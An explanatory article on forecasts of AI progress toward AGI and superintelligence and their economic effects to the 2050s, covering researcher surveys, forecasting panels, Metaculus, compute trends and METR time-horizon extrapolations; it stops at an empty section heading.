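# Forecasting AI progress toward superintelligence and its effect on the world economy to the 2050s

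## What is being forecast, and how the numbers work

Forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) estimate how capable AI systems will become, by what date, and with what effect on the economy. Many depend on the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work, or of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds them. Forecasters use surveys of researchers, trends in computing power and test scores, and economic theory. Most of the economic forecasts stop at 2050, and many cover only the United States.

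Forecasters disagree widely about future economic growth. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, staff of AI companies, policy researchers, the general public and superforecasters (people with a tested record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts). The median economist expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% in 2050, about the rate of recent years. Some AI researchers, by contrast, expect growth of 30% a year or more once AGI exists. This is usually called explosive growth, meaning that world output grows roughly ten times faster than it does today. In a 2024 review of the arguments, which Karger and colleagues summarise, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu give explosive growth about even odds by 2100, provided that someone builds AI that can broadly replace human labour.

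### Capability, adoption and output

A forecast of economic growth in 2050 depends on three separate predictions: what AI systems will be able to do, how widely and quickly people will use them, and how much that use will add to output. Forecasters can agree on one of these and still differ by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, gives the example of a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. Both may be right, because the computer scientist means the first such system, probably still inside the company that built it, and the economist means a change large enough to show up in national statistics.

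Forecasts of AI capability come mostly from computer scientists. Many start from effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency gains of better algorithms, and then estimate what AI will be able to do with a given amount of it. Feedback is the hardest part to forecast. AI systems already do some of the work of AI research, and if that speeds up the research enough, progress could accelerate sharply, which is known as an intelligence explosion. In some equations for this process, the growth rate rises with the quantity that is growing, so that the quantity reaches infinity at a definite date (a finite-time singularity). Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that frictions in finite natural systems usually slow growth long before such a date.

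History suggests that AI adoption may be slow. Sarma and colleagues cite research on the electrification of American factories, where sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the first installations. As reasons AI might spread faster, they note that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch and that capable AI could help with its own deployment. But the ChatGPT figure counts people trying a chatbot, which is closer to factories installing their first electric motors than to the later productivity gains, which came after factories were rebuilt.

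Economists estimate how AI adoption affects output, often as growth in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. Their estimates depend heavily on the elasticity of substitution, or how easily one input or task can replace another in production. When it is below one, the scarce task limits output. If AI designed new drugs in an afternoon but clinical trials still took years, the supply of approved drugs would depend mainly on the trials.

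Whether people disagree more about how fast AI will advance or about what it will do to the economy seems to depend on who is asked. The experts whom Karger and colleagues surveyed disagreed about long-run economic outcomes mainly because they differed on what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they differed on how quickly it would arrive. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the American public with the staff of Anthropic, the AI company that published the study. It found that 91% of the staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. But in both groups, people who thought AI would take over more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The two studies covered different respondents and outcomes, so they don't contradict each other, but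 neither supports a general claim that the dispute is entirely about technology or entirely about economics.

### What the terms mean

AGI has no agreed threshold. OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, but doesn't specify what counts as "most". Genewein and colleagues put AGI at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) sets a far higher bar. It requires a commercially available system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. A system that met the performance standard but exceeded the cost limit would not qualify.

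Two further terms come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour arrives when people could build machines that do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. In the group's latest survey, taken in December 2024 and published in September 2026, the median date was 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for full automation, according to the Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). These dates are 56 years apart, although the two definitions sound nearly equivalent. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so a machine that beats people at every task ought to beat them at every occupation too.

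That is a gap of 56 years, and AI Impacts says it doesn't know why it is so large. Its question about full automation asks when the machines *could* be built, whether or not anyone uses them, so the wording doesn't support Sarma and colleagues' reading that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. At least part of the gap must therefore come from how people respond to a question about tasks and a question about jobs, rather than from the time firms need to adopt the machines. This is a reason to distrust the precision of either date. Sarma and colleagues also list an older definition of HLMI, under which a machine need only do most human professions as well as a typical person. A date for that milestone can't be used as a date for HLMI as AI Impacts defines it.

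Transformative AI is a different sort of target because it is defined by its consequences. Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, introduced the term in 2016 for AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters often translate this into a tenfold increase in the rate of economic growth. Forecasting its arrival therefore requires assumptions about adoption and output, since even an extraordinary system would not qualify if nobody used it.

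Genewein and colleagues measure artificial superintelligence (ASI) against tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about as many as work in an entire specialised research field or a large corporation, spending ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably outperform such groups across virtually all areas of human activity, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The comparison fixes the technology at 2010 because better tools would raise the standard over time, and a group with unlimited access to new technology could in principle build an ASI first and then give it the problem.

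This definition excludes systems that are superhuman in only one field, such as AlphaGo at the board game Go. It also excludes a system that only equals human experts at everything, although some people would already call such a system superintelligent. The definition does allow a superintelligence to consist of millions of copies working in parallel, so getting from one human-level system to something that rivals a research field may depend partly on how many copies the available computers can run.

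### Reading a forecast date

A single year such as "2050" summarises a spread of probabilities. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts for the chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI, in the institute's strict sense, existed. The median expert answered 80%. The institute then asked when this would happen, assuming that it did. The experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% probability by 2039 and 75% by 2065.

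Half of the probability falls before the median year and half after it. The middle half falls in the years from 2039 to 2065, so on these figures AGI is as likely to arrive outside that range as inside it. "The median expert" is a different use of the word and means the expert whose answer is in the middle when all the answers are put in order.

All three years come from a forecast that is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. Multiplying each year's probability by 0.8, the chance that this condition is met, gives the overall chance of AGI by that year. The result is 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and 60% by 2065. If the probability between 2050 and 2065 is spread evenly, the overall chance reaches 50% around 2057, about seven years after the headline date. This calculation is rough because the 80% and the 2050 are medians of separate sets of answers, and no single expert may have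 given both.

The economists forecast 2.5% growth for 2050, taking every possibility into account. Karger and colleagues also asked them to forecast growth if AI surpassed humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, and their figure rose to 3.5%. Quoting the 3.5% without that condition would overstate the growth they expect.

A median also doesn't reflect how extreme the less likely outcomes are, so a forecaster can have a modest median and still see a real chance of very fast growth. Someone who gives a 90% chance to growth of 2.5% and a 10% chance to growth of 30% has a median forecast of 2.5% but an average of 5.25%.

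### What thirty years of growth add up to

Growth compounds because each year's growth rate applies to the previous year's output, which includes all earlier increases. At a yearly rate *g*, output after thirty years is (1 + *g*)³⁰ times its starting level.

| Growth per year | Output after thirty years (start = 1) | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 2.1 | 28 |
| 3% | 2.4 | 23 |
| 4% | 3.2 | 18 |
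| 10% | 17 | 7 |
| 30% | about 2,600 | under 3 |

The world economy's current growth rate is near the 3% row. The International Monetary Fund's October *World Economic Outlook* (2026) forecasts growth of 3.1% in 2026, down from 3.5% in 2025, and 3.4% in 2027, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). AI already contributes to those figures, largely through heavy investment in AI infrastructure, whereas most long-range forecasts are about productivity gains. World output was roughly $110 trillion in 2024 on the World Bank's measure, which converts national figures at official exchange rates.

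At 3% annual growth, world output would reach about $270 trillion at constant prices after thirty years. At 30%, it would reach nearly $290,000 trillion, or some $29 million a year for each of ten billion people. A forecast of 30% growth only *after* AGI implies much less output, and how much less depends on when AGI arrives. If the world economy grew at 3% for ten years and then at 30% for twenty, output would rise about 255-fold. With twenty years at 3% and ten at 30%, it would rise 25-fold. A ten-year difference in the arrival date, which a change in the definition of AGI can easily produce, therefore changes projected output by a factor of about ten.

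### Where AI stands in late 2026

Frontier models, the most advanced AI models, can now do some work that would take skilled specialists a long time, though unevenly and often at great expense. Genewein and colleagues list several examples, including a proof about a version of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. They cite OpenAI's own publications for the proof and the security flaws. A more standardised measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate. Task length is measured by how long the work takes a skilled human. In May 2026 the evaluation organisation METR put the time horizon of a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours 6 minutes,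 on software tasks and at 80% success. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that this was already close to what its experts had expected for the end of the year. Genewein and colleagues regard current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to be AGI. However, 22.3% of the 103 AI researchers polled by the news site Cybernews in October 2026 said that AGI already exists, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). The poll defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, and just over half of the respondents thought that reaching it would still take a fundamental breakthrough.

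## Surveys of AI researchers and forecasters on when human-level AI arrives

In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked people who work on AI when they expected human-level AI. They published the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They wrote to 549 people: participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), members of the Greek association for AI, and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. Of these, 170 (31%) replied, with response rates ranging from 10% among the Greek members to 65% among the AGI conference participants.

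Müller and Bostrom asked respondents by what year they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence, defined as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. They then asked how likely machine intelligence was to greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of that point and within thirty. The median answers were 10% and 75% overall, and 5% and 50% among the most-cited authors. People from the AGI conferences made up more than two-fifths of the sample, and they probably take the prospect more seriously than the average researcher. The 75% may therefore overstate what the field as a whole believed.

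### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts sends its survey to every author it can contact who published at leading machine-learning venues in a given year. Katja Grace has led the survey four times since 2016. It covered two conferences in 2016 and 2022, and six venues from 2023 onwards. According to the *FAQ* on its methods, the group pays respondents and keeps the invitation vague about the topic, so that people with strong views on the dangers of AI have no special reason to take part.

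The question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) sets a much higher threshold than Müller and Bostrom's because it covers every task. Respondents must ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and "think feasibility, not adoption". They must also assume that science continues without major disruption.

| Survey taken | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
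|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the 2016 results. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) first gave the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as 2059, and later data cleaning moved it to 2060. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the most recent round, which began with 19,874 invitations and 2,052 replies, according to Portfolio. The group then removed people it had invited by mistake. Even the newest figures reflect what researchers thought nearly two years ago.

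The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in a little over a year. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out during that time. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) also widened their list of venues, but they report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that this had no notable effect on opinion.

Answers about particular skills changed far less. Both surveys asked about the same 32 tasks, and the expected dates moved only one year earlier on average, with 11 moving later. Most of the tasks already had dates within about ten years, so they had less room to move. Even so, respondents in 2023 seem to have revised their long-term expectations for AI much more than their near-term ones.

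The forecasts for individual tasks also seem inconsistent with the HLMI date. In 2023 respondents expected AI to be able to solve long-standing mathematical problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, by 2050, three years after the date by which they gave even odds to machines that outperform people at every task. Different random groups answered the two questions, and the gap is small by the standards of these surveys, but it suggests that respondents didn't consider the hardest tasks individually before giving a date for all tasks.

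### From three answers to one curve

Nobody who takes the survey draws a full probability curve. Half of the respondents see three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and supply a number of years for each. The other half see three periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and supply a probability for each. AI Impacts then fits a gamma distribution to each person's three points. This is a family of curves with two adjustable numbers, a shape *k* and a scale *θ*, in which the chance that the milestone arrives within *t* years is

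*F*(*t*) = (1/Γ(*k*)) ∫₀^(*t*/*θ*) *x*^(*k*−1) *e*^(−*x*) d*x*

Here Γ(*k*) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Two adjustable numbers can't usually match three points exactly, so each fitted curve only approximates what the person said. The group then averages the curves of all *N* respondents at each date:

*F̄*(*t*) = [*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)] / *N*

The headline year is the one in which this average curve reaches 50%.

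This procedure is reasonable, but it affects some features of the headline result. Every gamma curve eventually reaches 100%, so the method cannot represent a respondent who thinks HLMI may never arrive. The average curve also differs from the typical respondent's answer. In 2016 the median respondent gave full automation a 50% chance after 100 years, whereas the average curve took about 120 years to reach 50%.

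A divided sample would make the headline year unstable. If half the respondents were certain that HLMI would arrive within 15 years and the other half were certain that it would take at least 60, the average curve would stay at 50% from year 15 to year 60. A handful of people changing sides could then move the headline year by 45 years. Real answers are spread more smoothly, but still widely. The 2023 curve reached 10% in 2027 and didn't reach 50% until 2047.

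### Why the wording changes the date

People who are asked for probabilities at fixed years give much later dates than people who are asked for years at fixed probabilities. In 2023 the fixed-years version put HLMI 34 years away, in 2057, and the fixed-probabilities version put it 17 years away, in 2040. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, so they weight the two equally to get the published date of 2047.

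The gap between HLMI and full automation of labour, 56 years in the latest survey, is larger still. AI Impacts puts the two questions to different people, so individual respondents are not contradicting themselves. In 2023, 1,714 respondents answered the HLMI question and 774 answered the full automation question. Because the survey software assigns the questions at random, the two groups should hold much the same views on average, so the gap must come from the questions. The gap was about 75 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023, so it has persisted through large changes in both forecast dates.

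Grace and colleagues list several possible causes of the gap without settling on one. Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues undisturbed, so respondents to the other question may have allowed for wars or other disasters. That probably can't explain much of the gap. If respondents gave HLMI an 85% chance by 2116 in an undisturbed world, they would have to see a 41% chance of a disruption preventing full automation to bring its probability down to 50% by the same year (0.85 × 0.59 ≈ 0.50).

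Respondents may also picture physical work when they think about occupations but only mental work when they think about tasks. The HLMI wording gives them no licence to do this. As Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, stresses, it covers all tasks and not only the intellectual ones. The survey contains some evidence against this explanation, too. Before the question on full automation, respondents name an existing occupation that they expect to be among the last that machines take over. If physical work were what held their dates back, one would expect builders and plumbers to dominate the answers. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 mentions, followed by the sciences with 77. Healthcare, which is partly physical, came third with 56. (Many of these AI researchers, in other words, thought that jobs like their own would go last.)

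This exercise may be part of the cause. Before giving a date for full automation, people consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers one by one, and then try to name the job they think is hardest to automate. Nobody asks the HLMI group to look for the hardest task. The later date may come from people having thought harder about what "every" means, which would be a reason to take it more seriously than most commentators do. But one vivid example of a difficult job could also push people's estimates too far into the future. An experiment that put the same exercise before the HLMI question could help separate the two explanations.

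Some respondents may also have ignored the instruction about feasibility and allowed time for firms to adopt the machines. Grace and colleagues raise this possibility based on their question testing, and the published answers don't rule it out.

One alternative to quoting the HLMI date alone is to pool the answers about tasks and occupations into a single forecast. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* does this and gives a 20% chance that full automation is feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. In that forecast, the mid-2050s are near the early end of the range researchers expect.

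### What researchers expect after human-level AI

AI Impacts has also asked whether an intelligence explosion would follow. Respondents read a short argument that, once AI systems do nearly all research and development, feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years, and then rated how likely the argument was to be broadly correct. The median answer was "about even" (41–60%) in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In 2016 the median was at the bottom edge of this range, with half of the respondents choosing 41% or more and half choosing 40% or less.

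| Median probability | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive technological progress within 2 years of HLMI | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Explosive technological progress within 30 years of HLMI | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| AI vastly better than humans within 2 years of HLMI | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AI vastly better than humans within 30 years of HLMI | 50% | 60% | 60% |

These answers barely changed while the forecast date of HLMI moved by 14 years, perhaps because recent advances gave researchers little evidence about what happens after human-level AI arrives. Only about 200 to 400 people answered each of these questions in any year. Müller and Bostrom's respondents had given similar figures a decade earlier, 10% and 75%, though their question started from less capable machines.

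Going by the medians in the bottom two rows of the table, superintelligence by the mid-2050s is possible but not the expected outcome. Someone who accepted those medians and was sure that HLMI would arrive in 2042 would put the chance of vastly superhuman AI by 2056 between 10% and 60%. Allowing for the chance that HLMI arrives much later would lower that estimate.

More recent answers are weaker evidence. The Cybernews poll of 103 researchers in October 2026 asked about superintelligence, meaning a system that considerably exceeds the best human experts across many intellectual fields. According to Playtech, 5.9% said it already exists, 20.6% expected it in six to ten years and 12.7% thought it might take more than 25 years. Even a perfectly random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points for a result near 50%.

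### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same panel every month. The panel consists of computer scientists, economists, people from industry and policy, and superforecasters, with members of the public for comparison. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the design.

In the survey of April and May 2026, superforecasters and experts both gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the superforecasters' median year for it was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. Both dates use the institute's strict definition of AGI, which covers every mainly non-physical occupation.

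The panel expects much faster progress on software. The median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 an AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median member of the public said 2037. Experts therefore expect a gap of about twenty years between an AI that can do a day of software work and one that meets the definition of AGI. Some of that gap must come from the words "every occupation" in the definition, since even one occupation that AI could not yet do would delay the date.

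The institute also asked how important AI would be by 2040, using a scale from the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture; and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. On average, experts gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. Superforecasters gave 34%, 23% and 8.5%.

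The panel had answered the same question nine months earlier, so the institute could compare each person's forecasts. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' mean rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The share of experts who considered level 8 the most likely grew from 38% to 53%. But about three-quarters of respondents stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one.

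The experts' average probabilities add up to a 35% chance that AI will matter at least as much as agriculture by 2040, but their AGI answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Part of the difference may be statistical, because the first figure is based on averages, which a few very high answers can pull up, and the second on medians. If the rest is real, some experts expect AI to matter as much as agriculture without having passed the institute's test for AGI.

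Critics have objected to questions that ask panellists to predict the panel's own answers. In an earlier survey, the institute described three scenarios for AI in 2030 and asked what share of panellists would say that each one matched reality best. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute's report presented as the probability of rapid progress. Commenters under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that these are different quantities. An expert might answer 23% because she expects an ambiguous outcome in which about a quarter of her colleagues choose the rapid scenario, even if she thinks that scenario is very unlikely to occur. The institute agreed and rewrote the passage to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario.

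This objection applies less to the AGI question, because it asks for the probability of an event, namely that more than half of the panel agrees. But that event is still a vote, so the 2050 date combines a belief about technology with a belief about how quickly experts will recognise it. A forecaster who expects AGI in 2045, followed by five years of argument among experts, should answer 2050. The institute has a practical reason for the wording, since there is no agreed test for AGI and a forecast needs some rule for deciding whether it came true.

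### Public forecasts on Metaculus

Metaculus, a website where anyone can make a forecast and revise it at any time, uses specific tests rather than a vote to decide when general AI has arrived. For its question on "weakly general" AI, a single system must pass a text-based Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns that require common sense, score well on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam and learn to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. For its harder question, on the "first general AI system", the system must pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, assemble a complicated model car from its instructions, answer exam questions across many subjects and solve hard programming problems.

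Benjamin Todd's *Shrinking AGI timelines* (2025), a review for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, tracked forecasts on the harder question. The median forecast fell from about 50 years away in 2020 to 2031 by December 2024, with a 25% chance by 2027. This drop was far larger than the one in the AI Impacts series over similar years.

The date is also much earlier than the expert panel's 2050, partly because of how Metaculus defines AGI. A system could pass all four tests and still be unable to run a long project or replace an accountant. But the Metaculus question is stricter about physical work, since the model car test requires a robot and the institute's definition excludes physical tasks. Metaculus forecasters also choose to take part, so they are likely to be unusually interested in AI.

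### What surveys are evidence of

Surveys are good evidence of what researchers believe, and better evidence of how those beliefs change. In 2023 the two ways of asking about HLMI gave dates 17 years apart, so the survey can't establish 2047 as the date researchers expect. But AI Impacts asked almost the same questions in the same proportions each time, so any distortion from the wording should affect every round in roughly the same way. Even the fixed-years version, which produces the later dates, gave a shorter wait in 2023 than both versions combined gave in 2022.

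None of this shows that the beliefs are accurate. Grace and colleagues note that their respondents are experts in AI with no known skill at forecasting, and the Forecasting Research Institute concluded in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* that the median expert on its panel was substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks. Averaging thousands of answers can cancel out individual errors, but not an error that most respondents share. The experts also disagree a great deal. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts on the institute's panel gave a probability of about 81% that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave about 30%.

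Surveys of AI researchers can be large without being representative. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) collected answers from more than 4,000 AI researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?*, but AI Impacts reports that only 4% of the people they approached took part. The response rate in AI Impacts' own latest survey was 10%. Most of the checks Grace has published on who responds concern answers about human extinction, but one bears on timing. In 2023, researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were 84% as likely as the average invitee to respond, and they expected HLMI 11 years earlier than researchers from elsewhere. A sample with a proportionate share of them would give a somewhat earlier date.

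The more serious gap is probably the shortage of researchers from the leading AI companies. AI Impacts draws its list from venues where these companies publish less and less, and it believes that its latest sample contains too few of their staff. Company researchers do seem to hold different views from academics. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025, and found those at universities more sceptical of explosive growth. Twenty-five interviews are too few to measure how large the difference is, but adding more company staff to the surveys would probably make the forecast dates earlier. It is less clear that the forecasts would be more accurate. Company researchers see unreleased systems before anyone else, but many also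 chose their jobs because they expected AI to advance quickly, and they stand to gain financially if it does.

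## Extending the trends in computing power and capability

Trend extrapolation, unlike a survey, takes a measured quantity that has grown at a fairly steady rate and assumes it will keep growing at that rate. One such quantity is effective compute, whose growth Genewein and colleagues break down into three factors.

| Factor | Growth per year | Growth over ten years | Length of record |
|---|---|---|---|
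| Computing power per dollar | about 1.5× | 58× | six decades |
| Spending on computing hardware | about 2.5× | 9,500× | one decade |
| Efficiency of algorithms | about 3× | 59,000× | one decade |

Together, these multiply effective compute by 11.25 each year, which Genewein and colleagues round down to ten. Ten years at that rate would multiply it by ten billion. For every copy of an AI model that companies can run today, they could then run more copies than there are people on Earth.

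The hardware figure is probably the most reliable of the three because it has the longest record. Spending depends on what investors will pay for and can change within a year. Algorithmic efficiency is difficult to measure. Researchers estimate it by comparing how much computing power older and newer methods need to reach the same test score. On a standard image-recognition test, the computing power needed to match the best result of 2012 has fallen about threefold a year, but one estimate for modern models is sixfold. Using six instead of three would make the ten-year total about a thousand times larger. Rounding the combined annual growth from 11.25-fold down to tenfold would make the ten-year total about three times smaller.

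### Limits on money, power, chips and data

Spending can't keep growing 2.5 times a year for long. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital investment for 2026, according to the technology site Tom's Hardware. Some of that money pays for things other than AI, but it is a reasonable starting point. At that growth rate, the four companies' investment would reach $4.5 trillion in 2028, $28 trillion in 2030 and about $70 trillion in 2031. If world output grew 3% a year, it would be about $135 trillion in 2031, so the four companies would be investing more than half of it. Their investment would exceed world output a year later.

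Spending would reach the limit sooner than that, because the world devotes only about a quarter of its output to investment of every kind, and the 2030 figure would already take up most of this. The four companies planned to spend 77% more in 2026 than they did in 2025, so their spending is already growing more slowly than 2.5 times a year. AI could raise the limit by making the world economy grow faster, but anyone who relies on this in a forecast has to explain where the extra growth comes from.

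Electricity would become a constraint at around the same time. If each dollar of hardware kept drawing the same amount of power, electricity demand would grow as fast as spending. The successor to a data centre that draws one gigawatt today would draw about 100 gigawatts in five years and 600 in seven. The United States uses a little under 500 gigawatts on average. More efficient chips would delay the constraint, while slow construction of power plants and grid connections could bring it forward.

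It is harder to put a date on the limit for chips. A new chip factory takes years to build, so if spending grows faster than supply, some of the extra money will only push up prices. Genewein and colleagues also point out that large systems can take longer to move data between chips than to compute with it. They treat the severity of this and the other limits as an open research question.

Training data has the earliest estimated shortage. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that AI developers will run out of high-quality text later this decade. This shortage may also be the easiest to get around. Models trained naively on their own output can get worse, but developers can have a model spend extra computing time improving its answers and then train the next model on the results. They can also train models by trial and error in simulated environments, which is already a growing part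 of training. Both methods make up for scarce data by using more computing power, which makes the limits on money and electricity matter more.

Progress would continue even if spending levelled off. Better hardware and algorithms would still cut the cost of running a given AI workload about fourfold each year, based on Genewein and colleagues' conservative figures. A job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 after six years and just under $1,000 after ten. If effective compute grew tenfold a year for five years and fourfold a year for the next five, it would increase a hundred-million-fold over the decade, a hundredth of the headline ten-billion-fold increase.

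Fourfold growth may be too optimistic if budgets stay flat, though. Maintaining the historical rate of improvement in chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s, according to research that Genewein and colleagues cite. Testing new algorithms also requires increasingly large experiments. Growth in hardware and algorithms has therefore depended partly on rising spending, and it would probably slow if spending stalled.

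### Measuring capability directly

Nobody knows exactly how much capability a given increase in effective compute produces. Test results have often improved predictably with scale, but Genewein and colleagues think capability could grow anywhere from linearly to exponentially if effective compute keeps growing exponentially. Many forecasters therefore extrapolate from measures of capability instead.

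METR's time horizon is the most widely used of these. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), and describes the current method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the work and takes the average time of those who succeed (a geometric mean) as the length of the task. It then gives each AI model more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and runs each one six times. Finally it fits a curve to the results, in which the chance of success at a task of length *t* falls as *t* rises:

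*P*(*t*) = 1 / [1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*]

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model should succeed half the time, and *β* controls how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. The horizon describes task difficulty, not how long the AI works on a task. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a 50% horizon of about three and a half minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. The Mythos preview reached at least 16 hours that spring, but METR warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

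The original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. In January 2026 METR (2026) switched to a larger set of tasks and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, compared with 109 days on the old set. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for the chart before a further update in November. Four and seven months are reasonable doubling times to compare, since four is close to the recent trend and seven to the longer-term one.

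The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A statistical model estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each AI model, which allows comparisons between models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. The scale has no natural unit. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. On OpenAI's own version of the index, the rise has been 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) on the Russian technology site iXBT.

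The two measures are closely related. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, and at 16.4 points, every 3.7 months. These figures don't independently confirm METR's trend, because the rule is based on the models that METR tested.

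### From twelve hours to a working year

A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 167 times the 12-hour horizon of February 2026, so reaching it would take log₂(2,000/12) ≈ 7.4 doublings. AI would reach a one-year horizon in mid-2028 if the horizon doubles every four months, or in mid-2030 if it doubles every seven months.

These dates depend much more on the doubling time than on the exact starting point. METR treats the human time for each task as precisely known, although some tasks had few successful attempts or none. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, LessWrong, 2026) allowed for this uncertainty. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. That error equals 1.2 doublings, so it would shift the mid-2028 date by about five months.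 ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR's harder tasks had gone to stronger professionals, which would also affect the doubling time.

The required success rate matters more. The Mythos preview's 80% horizon is 3 hours 6 minutes and would have to double 9.3 times to reach 2,000 hours, or one working year. Models would reach that one-year horizon in 2029 or 2031, depending on the doubling time. Even an 80% success rate would be poor for many jobs. If the fitted curve held at higher success rates, a model with the Mythos preview's 50% and 80% horizons would have a 99% horizon of about four minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. It expects horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar rate, since the 50% and 80% trends have been very similar. If so, requiring higher reliability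 would delay the one-year horizon without changing the growth rate much.

### Does a long time horizon mean general ability?

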